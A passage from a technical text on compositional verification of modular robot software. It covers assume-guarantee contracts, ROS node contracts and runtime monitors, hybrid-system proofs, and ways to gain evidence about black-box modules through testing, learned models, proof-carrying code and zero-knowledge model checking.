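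The scope of the new assessment may matter most for modular robots. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, when a modification has increased the risk, only the modification itself needs assessing. For a robot, this could mean checking only the new module. That check would reveal a conflict with installed modules only if the assessor counted the new module's effects on them as part of the modification.

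## Contracts that state what each module assumes and guarantees

Assessing only the new module can still reveal conflicts with the rest of the robot if the module's developer has written down what it needs from its surroundings. A contract states what the module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. Each developer proves one module against its own contract, and the integrator only compares the contracts of modules that connect, whereas the ethical substrate pools all the modules' declarations. When a developer updates a module, the other modules' proofs remain valid as long as the new version satisfies the old contract.

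### From module contracts to a property of the robot

A delivery robot might have two modules, a detector and a driving module. The detector measures the distance to the nearest person. It assumes that the corridor lights are on, and guarantees that its measurements are off by at most 5 centimetres. The driving module assumes that the measurements are off by at most 10 centimetres, and guarantees that the robot stays at least half a metre from people.

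Each developer first has to show that their module satisfies its own contract. The driving module's developer doesn't need the detector for this, but must allow for every possible error of up to 10 centimetres. The integrator then has to show that the detector's guarantee implies the driving module's assumption, which is easy here because an error of at most 5 centimetres is also at most 10. Together, these results show that if the lights are on, the measurements are accurate enough for the robot to keep its distance. The assumption about the lights becomes an assumption of the whole robot, and the owner of the building has to satisfy it.

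If the owner buys a cheaper detector that is accurate to 15 centimetres, the comparison fails, even though both modules still satisfy their own contracts.

*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes a contract as a triple, $\langle A \rangle\, M\, \langle P \rangle$. The triple is true if every system that contains the module $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $P$. The simplest rule for two modules is

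$$\frac{\langle A \rangle\, M_1\, \langle P \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_2\, \langle A \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P \rangle}$$

where "true" stands for no assumption at all and $\parallel$ for running together. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) gives a short proof for communicating programs. Suppose the pair had a run that breaks $P$. Since $M_2$ satisfies $A$, its part of that run is something $A$ allows. So $M_1$ could break $P$ in surroundings that satisfy $A$, which contradicts the statement on the upper left.

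The same paper proves the converse, that if the pair satisfies $P$, some assumption $A$ always makes the rule work. One can let $A$ describe everything $M_2$ does. But then the developer of $M_1$ has to analyse all of $M_2$ and the contract saves no work, so a useful assumption is much shorter than the module it describes.

### When two modules rely on each other

In the delivery robot, the reasoning goes in one direction, from the lights to the detector to the wheels. Feedback complicates this. Take a robot that carries a tray. Its driving module never exceeds the speed limit that the arm module requests, and the arm module requests whatever the current speed is, so as not to slow the robot needlessly. Let $x$ be the speed and $y$ the requested limit, both in metres per second. These two contracts are true:

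$$y \le 1 \Rightarrow x \le 1 \qquad\qquad x \le 1 \Rightarrow y \le 1$$

The values $x = y = 5$ satisfy both contracts, because both assumptions are then false and neither guarantee applies. The contracts therefore do not ensure that both values stay at or below 1.

Time can break the circle. If each module responds only to the other's earlier messages, the contracts become

$$y_0, \dots, y_k \le 1 \Rightarrow x_{k+1} \le 1 \qquad\qquad x_0, \dots, x_k \le 1 \Rightarrow y_{k+1} \le 1$$

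A robot that starts at rest has $x_0 = y_0 = 0$, so both values are at most 1 at step 1, then at step 2, and so on. As with Abadi and Lamport's two components, neither module can be the first to break the limit. The argument depends on acceptable starting values and on the delay, so it fails if the two modules respond to each other within the same step.

It also needs safety properties, since only they have a first moment of violation. When the fetching and docking modules waited for each other forever, there was no moment at which either did something wrong. Liveness properties are usually put in an order, so that each relies only on earlier ones. For example, the docking module could guarantee to release the base after one minute whether or not the arm has folded. This guarantee depends on nothing, so the fetching module can rely on it and finish, and the docking module can then rely on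 the arm being folded. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) credits Stark with a proof rule for liveness properties that do not depend on each other in a circle, and McMillan with one for those that do. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) uses a format that helps to separate safety from liveness. Each half of a contract has one part for how things start, one for what always holds, and one for what must happen again and again.

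Some rules called "circular" don't use circular reasoning. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) extends such a rule to modules that behave partly at random, with probabilities that may be unknown. The proof in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) starts from a property that one module has without any help. In the tray robot, the two modules rely on each other for different things, in a fixed order. The driving module might always accelerate gently, whatever the arm does. If acceleration is gentle, the arm module keeps the tray level. If the tray is level, the load never shifts, so the driving module never has to make an emergency stop.

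### Contracts for ROS nodes

Luckcuck and colleagues published their method for ROS in a robotics journal in August 2026. They write contracts in first-order logic. A node's contract means

$$A(i) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, G(o)$$

where $i$ stands for the inputs, $o$ for the outputs and $\Diamond$ for "eventually". If the node receives an input that satisfies $A$, it will at some later time publish an output that satisfies $G$. They chose "eventually" because computation takes time and they had no precise timing constraints.

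The rule for two nodes in a chain is

$$\frac{A_1(i_1) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, G_1(o_1) \qquad A_2(i_2) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, G_2(o_2) \qquad o_1 = i_2 \qquad G_1(o_1) \Rightarrow A_2(i_2)}{A_1(i_1) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, G_2(o_2)}$$

If one node sends its output to several others, its guarantee must imply each of their assumptions. If several nodes send output to one node, their guarantees together must imply its assumption, and their outputs must remain available after publication so that all the inputs are there at the same time. A rule for loops follows from these three. The rules exclude contracts that depend on each other, so they do not cover the tray robot.

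An engineer first simplifies the robot's graph of nodes, for instance by merging related nodes and leaving out well-tested libraries. The engineer then writes a contract for each remaining node in the ROS Contract Language (RCL). Each contract lists the node's inputs and outputs, the ROS topics that carry them, and the node's assumptions and guarantees. The engineer applies the rules by hand. A tool called Vanda checks the grammar of the contracts and turns them into runtime monitors.

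### The nuclear inspection rover

The method's main test uses a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store and returns to the entrance if the radiation is dangerous. Luckcuck and colleagues reduce the rover's software to four nodes.

| Node | Assumes | Guarantees | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | nothing | exactly one estimated position | code review |
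| Navigation | exactly one estimated position | reports arrival if and only if the estimate matches the commanded destination | 47 simulated drives |
| Radiation sensor | a reading of 0 or more | marks the waypoint as inspected and labels the reading green (below 120), orange (120 to below 250) or red (250 and above) | proof by hand |
| Agent | the label is green, orange or red | commands the rover to inspect the waypoint, move to the next one or return to the entrance | model checking |

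The agent sends commands to the navigation and sensor nodes, which send their outputs back to the agent. Although the data travel in a loop, the contracts do not depend on each other circularly, because no node's assumption concerns the agent's commands.

To derive a property of the whole rover, Luckcuck and colleagues apply the rule for several inputs. They have to show that the guarantees of the navigation and sensor nodes imply the agent's assumption. This holds by definition, because the label's data type allows only green, orange and red. They conclude that if the rover has a single estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative, the agent's guarantee will eventually hold.

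The derivation is valid but establishes little, because the agent's assumption would also hold if a faulty sensor node labelled every reading green. A localisation node that always reported the entrance as the rover's position would also satisfy its contract, and the agent would then issue commands that were correct for the entrance even when the rover was elsewhere. To exclude these cases, the agent's contract would have to assume that the label matches the actual radiation and that the reported position is accurate to within some distance.

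Luckcuck and colleagues say the agent's guarantees support the rover's four requirements, but this is doubtful for two of them. One requires the rover to inspect every waypoint unless the radiation there is red, whereas under the contract the rover also goes back at orange. Another requires the rover to eventually inspect all waypoints or end the mission because of high radiation. But no contract guarantees that the rover ever reaches a waypoint, because the navigation node only guarantees that it reports arrival correctly. If a fallen barrel blocked the way, all four nodes could satisfy their contracts while the rover stood still. The agent's program responds to a failed move by logging it.

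The agent's contract also contains a slip. In words, the agent must send the rover to the entrance if the radiation is dangerous or there is no next waypoint. The formula has this structure:

$$\forall i:\ (\text{label is orange or red}) \vee (\text{there is no waypoint } i+1)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{return to the entrance}$$

Nothing in it ties $i$ to the rover's current waypoint. There is no waypoint 13, so $i = 12$ always makes the condition true, and the rover must always return to the entrance. But another guarantee requires the agent to inspect any uninspected waypoint it has reached, so no agent could satisfy the contract as written. The rules didn't expose the problem, because they compare guarantees with assumptions and don't test whether a guarantee is achievable. The model checker and the monitor didn't expose it either, because both used versions without the faulty clause.

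### Evidence for the four nodes

The link between a contract and the check of its node is informal. An engineer reads the contract, chooses a suitable method and must judge whether the check matches the contract.

The reviewers found that the localisation node's message format can hold only one position. They considered an experiment pointless because the simulated sensors had no noise.

To test navigation, a program sent the rover to random places in the store and compared each destination with the rover's true position. The error averaged 21.4 centimetres and ranged from 8 to 43. Luckcuck and colleagues had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres and concluded that the node meets its contract. The average error is within that tolerance, but at least one run exceeded it. They also report a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, but the two extreme runs alone bring the standard deviation of the 47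 runs to at least 3.7 centimetres, so they probably meant 4 centimetres. It is unclear which node caused the largest error. Navigation may have stopped too early, or it may have stopped where the estimated position matched the destination but the estimate was wrong. Neither contract limits the error of the estimate.

For the agent, the model checker confirmed that the rover moves on after each safe waypoint and heads for the entrance after the last one or after an orange or red label. The guarantee about inspection was harder to express because the agent's "inspect" command does not name a waypoint, so a program that skipped waypoint 4 would still pass once it inspected waypoint 5. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore added a version that refers to the agent's record of its inspections. This version is closer to the intention, but it depends on the record being correct.

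A hand proof shows that a short program assigns the radiation sensor's labels correctly. The full proofs in the appendix use thresholds of 10 and 20 instead of the contract's 120 and 250. The same steps work with either pair, but a program that followed the appendix would assign the red label to a harmless reading of 50.

Contracts also let engineers replace a node. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a second agent in Dafny, a programming language with automatic proof support, and verified it against a version of the same contract. They note that a replacement could have extra abilities, such as taking samples, if it still satisfies the contract. However, a contract restricts only the behaviour it mentions, so an extra ability could be harmful without violating it.

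In a second example, they applied the rules to a rover that does not use ROS. Earlier work had verified that this rover never runs out of battery, but with the new rules they could derive only that it recharges fully when required. The earlier method starts from a property the engineer wants and tries to prove it from the contracts. The new rules derive whatever follows from the contracts, which may uncover unexpected behaviour, but engineers will notice that a property is missing only if they look for it.

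### Monitoring the contracts while the robot runs

Vanda translates each guarantee into a pattern that the node's messages must match. A framework called ROSMonitoring then runs the monitors as additional ROS nodes, which subscribe to the relevant topics and publish an error message when they find a violation. Some information, such as the agent's belief about which waypoint it had reached, never appeared on a topic, so Luckcuck and colleagues had to change the rover's software to publish it. Over 30 runs, the monitors added negligible time to the rover's round on average.

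Vanda monitors guarantees but not assumptions. An assumption about another node often needs no separate monitor, because that node's guarantee already covers it. But no monitor checks the assumptions about the outside world. When a guarantee fails, the monitor also cannot distinguish a faulty node from one whose assumption did not hold. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest adding monitors for assumptions.

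The monitors are also limited to topics. ROS nodes can also communicate through services (requests with a reply) and actions (long-running tasks). A later version of ROSMonitoring covers services, and *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) covers actions, but Vanda does not yet use either.

### Stating confidence in each module

The rover's four checks differ in strength, but a list of satisfied contracts does not show this. Cardoso and colleagues proposed recording whether each component has undergone testing, simulation-based testing or formal verification. In their example, the detection component has undergone only testing, while the planner and the agent have undergone all three. They argue that confidence is highest when several methods support the same component.

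They give no formula for the whole robot, and the 2026 paper still leaves this to future work. If someone could assign each contract a probability of being satisfied, a simple bound would be available:

$$P(\text{all contracts hold}) \ \ge\ 1 - \sum_k (1 - p_k)$$

If four nodes meet their contracts with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99, all the contracts hold with a probability of at least 0.83. This bound is correct even if the failures are related. But it is hard to say what probability a code review justifies, and the bound doesn't account for the risk that the contracts themselves are wrong or incomplete.

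### Proofs for robots in continuous motion

A guarantee that a robot will "eventually" stop is too vague if it must stop before it hits somebody. *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2018) uses contracts with explicit times and distances. The contracts are for hybrid systems, which combine a controller's separate decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations.

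Their example has three components. A remote control advises a speed. An obstacle, which may be a person, moves at up to a maximum speed $S$. A robot follows the advice unless the obstacle is too close. The remote control guarantees that its advice never changes by more than $D$ at once. The obstacle's contract limits its position $p$ by

$$|p - p^-| \le S \cdot (t - t^-)$$

where $p^-$ is its previous position and $t - t^-$ the time since then. The robot assumes the same limit for the positions it measures. Its controller runs at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds and accepts an advised speed $d$ only if the distance to the obstacle is greater than $(d + S)\,\varepsilon$. With $S = 1.5$ metres per second, $d = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ seconds, the robot needs more than 0.4 metres. This is the most by which the gap could shrink before the controller runs again.

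The safety property is that a moving robot never occupies the same position as the obstacle, so it doesn't rule out a person walking into a robot that has stopped. In the model, the robot can stop instantly, so a real robot would need extra room to brake.

The main theorem concerns two components that each satisfy their contracts and have compatible connections. If the connected inputs and outputs agree at the start, the composed system satisfies the safety properties and output guarantees of both components. The theorem extends to larger systems built by adding one component at a time. Components exchange values at the end of each cycle, after the motion, so a controller always works with inputs from an earlier cycle. This provides the delay that the tray robot needed.

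The proofs use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Müller and colleagues wrote a program that assembles the proof of the whole system from the proofs of its parts, and the prover's core checks every step. The rover's contracts have no such formal link to the checks of its nodes. Like most proofs about robots, the KeYmaera X proofs cover a mathematical model rather than the code.

The method can catch a problem caused by a noisy sensor before anyone has built anything. Suppose each position measurement can be off by up to 5 centimetres. The obstacle moves at most 30 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, but two successive measurements can differ by 40. The obstacle's guarantee then no longer implies the robot's assumption, so the compatibility proof fails. Müller and colleagues repair the proof by adding twice the maximum error to the distance in the robot's assumption. The robot's controller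 then needs a change and a new proof, but the proofs for the obstacle and the remote control stay the same.

### Contracts for the self-defence and detainee modules

Robert's two modules can also have contracts. As before, $s$ means that there is a sparkbot in front of Robert, $c$ that it is in custody, $a$ that Robert attacks it, and $h$ that Robert holds it unharmed.

| | Self-defence module | Detainee module |
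|---|---|---|
| Assumes | $s \rightarrow \neg c$: any sparkbot Robert meets is at large | $c \rightarrow \neg a$: Robert does not attack a sparkbot in custody |
| Guarantees | $s \rightarrow a$: Robert attacks any sparkbot it meets | $s \rightarrow c$ and $c \rightarrow h$: Robert takes any sparkbot it meets into custody and holds it unharmed |

On the rescue robot, which doesn't take prisoners, the self-defence module's assumption is always true. When the handlers install the detainee module, they have to show that its guarantees imply this assumption, but the guarantees don't imply it. If Robert meets a sparkbot, $s \rightarrow c$ implies that it is in custody, while the assumption requires it to be at large. The check also fails in the other direction, because the detainee module assumes that Robert will leave the sparkbot alone, and the self-defence module makes Robert attack it.

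Either failure is enough to stop the installation, so only one of the two developers needs to have written down the assumption. If neither did, there is nothing to compare, so every connection passes and Robert attacks its prisoner. The detainee module's developer might have tested the module on a robot that never attacks anything and concluded that prisoners are always safe. Or the developer might have guaranteed only that the module itself never issues a harmful command, which is true on any robot.

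The handlers could still find the problem by stating the property they want the whole robot to have, $c \rightarrow h$, and trying to derive it from these weaker contracts. The attempt would fail because the contracts don't rule out an attack by another module. This is a good reason to start with the desired property, as in the earlier battery proof.

A runtime monitor for the detainee module's guarantee, the kind Vanda generates, would report a violation only after Robert had harmed the prisoner. A monitor for the self-defence module's assumption would report the first sparkbot in custody, possibly before the attack, but Vanda does not generate monitors for assumptions.

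### Finding an assumption nobody wrote down

A computer can work out some assumptions. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* describes the weakest assumption of a module, which holds in exactly those surroundings where the module satisfies its property. If the developer of the self-defence module had specified that Robert must never harm a prisoner, and had included custody in the model, a computer could have produced the assumption "no sparkbot is in custody". But an assumption can only use the variables in the model, and a rescue robot's model has no variable for custody.

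The earlier case of a sparkbot with a flat battery suggests a more general assumption, that any sparkbot Robert meets can hurt it. The developer could have written this down without thinking of prisoners. The handlers would still have needed a statement that sparkbots in custody are harmless, but the written assumption would have given them a reason to check.

### Timing

The repaired self-defence rule spares sparkbots in custody, so it works only if the detainee module reports which ones are in custody. A guarantee that the module eventually reports custody is too weak, because a report that arrives after the attack would satisfy it. The rule that outputs remain available can also do harm, because an old message that a sparkbot is at large stays available after it has become false.

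Suppose a message takes up to 0.5 seconds to arrive, and a blow lands up to 0.3 seconds after the self-defence module decides to strike. If the detainee module reports a capture only when it happens, Robert can hit a prisoner up to 0.8 seconds later. The detainee module must therefore announce each capture at least 0.8 seconds ahead. The self-defence module then receives the announcement at least 0.3 seconds before custody begins, so any blow it had already decided on lands before the sparkbot becomes a prisoner.

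The revised contracts also avoid circular reasoning in the same way as those for the tray robot with gentle acceleration. The detainee module announces captures without relying on the self-defence module. Given these announcements, the self-defence module never strikes a prisoner, so the detainee module can guarantee that prisoners remain unharmed.

The figure of 0.5 seconds needs evidence too. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes work by Dust and colleagues, who model ROS 2 programs as automata with clocks and use a model checker to verify delays and look for overflowing message buffers. They can analyse one node or a whole processing chain, and for Robert the whole chain matters. An unrelated module that shares the processor could also slow the messages down, so installing a better camera program might invalidate the 0.5-second figure without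 changing either contract.

### Physical effects outside the messages

Even with correct timing, Robert might swing at a free sparkbot while holding a prisoner in its other hand, lose its balance and fall on the prisoner. The self-defence module would still have satisfied its revised contract, because Robert struck no sparkbot in custody. The swing would have affected the prisoner through Robert's body, and a graph of ROS nodes and topics does not show that physical connection.

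The model of the tele-operated robot suggests a way to include such effects. It gives the obstacle a contract, although the obstacle is not software, and treats the measurement of the obstacle's position as a connection. Robert's tilt could similarly be an output of the self-defence module and an input of the detainee module, with a limit of, say, 5 degrees. Müller and colleagues' method partly enforces this, because it forbids components to share any changing variable except a common clock. If one component changes the tilt and another depends on it, the value must pass through a connection, where the integrator has to compare the guarantee with the assumption. The method does not cover effects that are missing from the model.

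Delays are another gap between the model and the physical robot. Connections in the 2018 method may add errors to a value, but they transmit it instantly. In a separate benchmark for component-based proofs, Müller, Mitsch and colleagues list communication delay among the aspects such proofs have to consider.

People and other robots may not follow the contracts that a model gives them. If the model assumes that an obstacle moves no faster than 1.5 metres per second and someone runs towards the robot at 5 metres per second, the proof no longer applies, even if every module is working correctly. A monitor for this assumption could detect the runner and make the robot slow down or move away, but only if the sensors reach far enough to give it time.

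## Evidence about a module whose internals are unknown

An integrator can compare contracts without seeing any code. For the delivery robot, the integrator needed only the detector's guaranteed error and the error the driving module could tolerate. Someone still has to examine or test the detector to establish that it is that accurate. An installer who buys a black-box module has its contract and can watch its inputs and outputs, but cannot inspect the code to confirm that the module meets the contract.

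Suppliers may hide a module's code to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers. A neural network may be a black box even if its supplier hides nothing. An installer can still get evidence about such modules in several ways, which differ in how much the supplier must hand over and how much the installer must take on trust.

### Counting test runs without a failure

For testing, the supplier hands over a working copy of the module, and the installer runs it and counts the failures. Suppose that the module fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, independently each time. The probability that $n$ runs all succeed is then $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ successes, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the failure rate at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

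$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. 3,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1%. One failure among them would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

For a robot that meets 50 sparkbots a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean one failure every 20 days. To lower the bound to one in a million, the installer would need three million successful runs, or nearly six years of continuous testing at a minute each, and no number of runs can show that the module never fails.

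The bound also applies only to the conditions in the test, in the proportions in which they occurred. If 30 of the 3,000 runs took place in the dark, the bound for darkness alone is about 10%. If the owner then installs a night-patrol module and half of all encounters happen in the dark, an overall failure rate of nearly 5% would be consistent with the same test record. The test gives no bound for conditions that never occurred in it. Robert's self-defence module could have had a perfect record over 3,000 encounters on the rescue robot without ever being tested with a prisoner.

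It is also easy to run tests that are not independent. If the module always responds the same way to the same inputs, repeating one scenario 3,000 times gives no more evidence than running it once. A module can also detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test. The installer therefore has to trust that the test conditions resemble the robot's future work and that the module behaves the same when nobody is testing it. If the supplier ran the tests, the installer must also trust the supplier's report.

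### Learning a model from inputs and outputs

An installer can use tests to reconstruct how the module works, rather than to count failures. In 1987, Dana Angluin published L\*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from the answers to two kinds of questions: how the machine responds to a particular sequence of inputs, and whether a proposed model of the machine is correct. If the model is wrong, the answer to the second question includes an input sequence on which the model and the machine differ.

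Suppose a robot has a self-defence module whose internals are hidden, and the module must not strike while the robot holds any prisoner. The module receives the messages "capture" and "release", and after each sequence of messages the learner tests whether the module would strike. The tests might give the following results.

| Messages so far | Would it strike? |
|---|---|
| none | yes |
| release | yes |
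| capture | no |
| capture, release | yes |
| capture, capture | no |

L\* treats two sequences as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that, when added to both, produces different responses from the module. Two states are enough to explain this table. In the first, the robot has no prisoner and may strike. In the second, it has a prisoner and may not strike, and any release leads back to the first state. The model therefore predicts that the module would strike after "capture, capture, release", although one prisoner remains.

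That prediction may be wrong, because the real module might count its prisoners. In 1999 Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis published a method for such cases, which they called black-box checking. A model checker searches the learned model for a sequence of inputs that violates the required property, and the tester runs any such sequence on the real module. If the module strikes, the tester has found a real fault. If it doesn't, the model was wrong, and L\* uses the sequence to add a third state, for two prisoners.

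A learned model with no violations is harder to deal with, because nobody can confirm that the model is correct. The tester must try enough message sequences to rule out any difference between the model and the module, which is possible only given an upper bound on the module's number of states. Without a bound, the module could still misbehave after a sequence longer than any the tester tried. Even with a bound, the number of tests can grow exponentially with the difference between the bound and the number of states in the learned model. Suppose a module misbehaves only after one particular series of 20 messages, each either "capture" or "release". There are 1,048,576 such series, and a tester who knows nothing else about the module may have to try them all.

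The supplier therefore has to hand over a copy of the module and an upper bound on the number of states it can have. The installer can check the module's responses but must trust the bound. The size of the module's memory gives a bound that requires less trust, but it's rarely useful, because even 32 bits allow over four billion states. The tester also needs a reliable way to reset the module before each sequence, and must know all the inputs that matter. A module that changes its behaviour on a certain date would pass if the tester did not treat the clock as an input.

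### Learning what the hidden module has to do

The installer often doesn't need a model of the whole module. Jamieson Cobleigh, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Corina Păsăreanu showed in 2003 how to use L\* to instead learn the assumption $A$ that links two modules in the rule for contracts. Their tool had models of both modules, but the installer can use the same procedure to work out what the rest of the robot requires of a hidden module.

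Suppose the hidden module is a planner, and the robot must never drive with its arm extended. The installer has a model of everything else, and knows that the motor software carries out each command it receives. The first candidate for $A$ allows the planner to send any commands. A model checker finds that the series "arm out, drive" breaks the requirement, so $A$ must exclude it. The next candidate might forbid driving at any time after the arm has been out. This also excludes "arm out, arm in, drive", which the model checker shows the rest of the robot handles safely. The candidate is therefore too strict, and the learner loosens it. The resulting rule has two states and forbids drive commands between "arm out" and "arm in".

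The planner may be a neural network with billions of parameters, but the installer now needs evidence only that it follows one short rule. The installer can test the planner, ask the supplier for a proof or run a monitor generated from the rule. Testing still leaves the uncertainty described above, but good tests are easier to design for one rule than for everything a planner might do.

### Proofs delivered with the code

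George Necula's proof-carrying code, from 1997, leaves most of the work to the supplier. The installer publishes a safety policy, and the supplier delivers the executable program with a proof that it obeys the policy. A program on the installer's side reads the executable and computes a logical statement, the verification condition, which must be true for the code to obey the policy. A second, small program then checks that the proof establishes this statement. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a program can check one mechanically, step by step.

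Take the gripper module that lowers every force command $f$ above 20 newtons to 20 before publishing it. If the policy sets a limit of 20 newtons, the verification condition is

$$(f > 20 \rightarrow 20 \le 20) \;\wedge\; (f \le 20 \rightarrow f \le 20)$$

Both halves are obviously true. If the supplier raised the limit in the code to 40, the installer's program would compute a different statement:

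$$(f > 40 \rightarrow 40 \le 20) \;\wedge\; (f \le 40 \rightarrow f \le 20)$$

This is false for any $f$ above 20, so it has no proof, and the old proof doesn't match it. The installer therefore doesn't need to trust the supplier, and anyone who alters the program in transit has to supply a valid proof for the altered version. The installer still has to trust the policy, the two checking programs and their description of how the processor executes code.

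This method keeps the source code and design documents private, but the installer's computer must read the executable, and a competitor who buys a copy could take it apart. The policy must also be a statement about the program, such as "never publish more than 20 newtons". A policy like "never hurt a prisoner" can be used only after somebody has described prisoners and injuries in terms of the module's inputs and outputs.

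### Proofs that keep the module secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs to show that a secret system meets a public specification. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a value computed from the secret description of the system and random numbers. The commitment reveals nothing about the description, and the supplier cannot later find a different description that fits it.

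The proof works as follows for a docking module that must never wait forever for the arm to fold. The supplier publishes a list of five possible states and gives each a number.

| State | Number |
|---|---|
| waiting, three attempts left | 3 |
| waiting, two attempts left | 2 |
| waiting, one attempt left | 1 |
| docked | 0 |
| given up | 0 |

If every step from a waiting state leads to a state with a lower number, the module can never wait for more than three steps in a row. Numbers used in this way are called a ranking function. Five states allow 25 transitions, including those from a state to itself, and six would break the rule: from 3 to 3, from 2 to 3 or 2, and from 1 to 3, 2 or 1. Anyone can list these six from the published table, but only the supplier knows which transitions the module has. The supplier proves that none of the six is among them without revealing to the installer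 which of the other 19 are.

The supplier constructs a polynomial that equals 1 at the points representing the module's transitions and 0 at the points representing all other transitions. The supplier commits to this polynomial and proves that it equals 0 at the six forbidden points. The proof consists of two elements of a mathematical group, however many states the system has, but the supplier's work grows with the square of the number of states because every pair of states is a possible transition.

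Berrang and colleagues have a second method, which avoids listing states, for systems whose rules are linear inequalities between whole numbers. Suppose a driving module's secret rule is that its next speed $v$ satisfies $v \le 80$, in centimetres per second, and the public limit is 100. A violation would need $v \ge 100$, or $-v \le -100$. Adding this to $v \le 80$ gives $0 \le -20$, which is impossible, so no violation can occur. By Farkas' lemma, any set of linear inequalities with no solution can be combined to give a contradiction of this kind. The supplier proves that a suitable combination exists without revealing it or the module's limit of 80, so the installer learns only that the module stays below the public limit.

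The prototype's running times on a machine with 32 processors and 64 gigabytes of memory show the strengths of each method. In the table, "listing" is the first method and "inequalities" is the second.

| System | States | Listing: preparation | Listing: proof | Listing: check | Inequalities: proof | Inequalities: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake that opens a network connection | about 390 | 14 s | 2 s | 0.2 s | 1 min | 10 s |
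| Client requesting a network address, short waits | about 3,600 | 31 min | 1 min | 38 s | 25 min | 3 min |
| The same client, long waits | about 2 million | not run | not run | not run | 25 min | 3 min |
| Scheduler for five processes | about 1,200 | 33 min | 12 s | 3 s | out of memory | not run |

The preparation is mainly listing the forbidden transitions, and the installer has to make the same list. The time the second method takes depends on the number of rules, so lengthening the client's waits does not slow it down. The scheduler has far fewer states than the client with long waits, but it has 38,427 conditions to prove, compared with 2,847 for the client.

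These systems are much simpler than a robot's control software. Berrang and colleagues leave continuous motion to future work, so their methods might suit the part of a module that chooses among a few modes, but not yet the part that controls an arm. A supplier may fail to find a suitable ranking function for a module that meets its specification, so a missing proof does not show that the module is faulty.

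The published material can reveal secrets even though the proof does not. Readers can tell from the numbers for the docking module that it never waits for more than three steps. In an extreme case, the specification and ranking function could determine the whole system. Berrang and colleagues leave it to users to choose material that doesn't reveal too much, and say that how to do this systematically is an open problem. Installers also have to trust the setup of the first method, which uses a secret random number that nobody may keep. Anyone who knew the number could forge proofs, so many parties usually generate it jointly, which keeps it secret as long as at least one of them is honest.

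A supplier might instead publish the module's rules but not the proof that they are safe, because the proof could reveal how the supplier's software searches for proofs or where a system's weak points are. Many verification problems amount to showing that a logical formula has no solution. The formula might, for example, describe a run in which the module obeys all its rules and still breaks a requirement. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) is about zero-knowledge proofs for the case where the formula is public and only the derivation is secret.

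Memory is the main obstacle. The earlier method succeeded on 220 of 510 proofs from a 2002 solver competition and ran out of its 32 gigabytes of memory on the other 290. It had to split every long step into many small ones and store each intermediate result. Checking the long steps directly raised the number of successes to 281 but revealed the length of each step, and so something about the hidden proof. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore make all steps the same length by padding short ones and dividing long ones. With a length of 16, their method certifies about 62% more proofs than the earlier one and hides the original lengths, though the verifier still learns how many steps the padded proof has.

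### From the proved description to the installed program

A commitment prevents the supplier from proving properties of one description and later presenting another. But the robot runs an executable program, which may differ from the description. Every proof about a model leaves open whether the program matches it, and this is harder to check when the installer isn't allowed to see the model.

Zero-knowledge compilation can provide some of this evidence. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) runs the compiler, the program that turns source code into an executable, in a system that also produces a receipt. By checking the receipt, an installer can confirm that the executable came from the stated source code. An 83-kilobyte C program took 0.07 seconds to compile normally and 979 seconds to compile with a receipt. The receipt was 114 megabytes and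 took 69 seconds to check. Even for a 0.14-kilobyte program, checking took 48 seconds.

These overheads would be tolerable for an app store, where the supplier compiles a module once and each owner checks the receipt once. But the receipt is about C code, and the proofs of Berrang and colleagues are about a graph of states or a set of inequalities, so somebody would still have to show that the code and the graph or inequalities describe the same module.

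### Certificates with conditions

A supplier who won't show the code to every installer may be willing to show it to one assessor under a confidentiality agreement. The assessor can then use any method that requires access to the internals, and the installer receives a certificate. An ordinary certificate is hard to write for a module that will run alongside unknown modules, because the assessor cannot know how good their data will be.

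Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp proposed conditional safety certificates for this situation. Each certificate contains several guarantees and the conditions under which each one holds. The assessor does the difficult work before the module is sold, and the machine evaluates the conditions when modules are connected. Schneider and Trapp's examples include tractors, which farmers connect to implements from other manufacturers.

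A driving module's certificate might look like this.

| If the detector's certified error is at most | the driving module guarantees to keep its distance from people at up to |
|---|---|
| 5 cm | 1.5 m/s |
| 15 cm | 0.5 m/s |
| no certified value | 0 m/s (it stays parked) |

Replacing the delivery robot's detector with one accurate to 15 centimetres made the comparison fail under the simple contracts. This certificate lets the robot continue to work with that detector at a lower speed. If the detector's guarantee depends on the corridor lights, the robot evaluates that condition first and passes the result on. It can repeat the evaluation whenever the owner adds or removes a module, or when a sensor detects that the lights have gone out.

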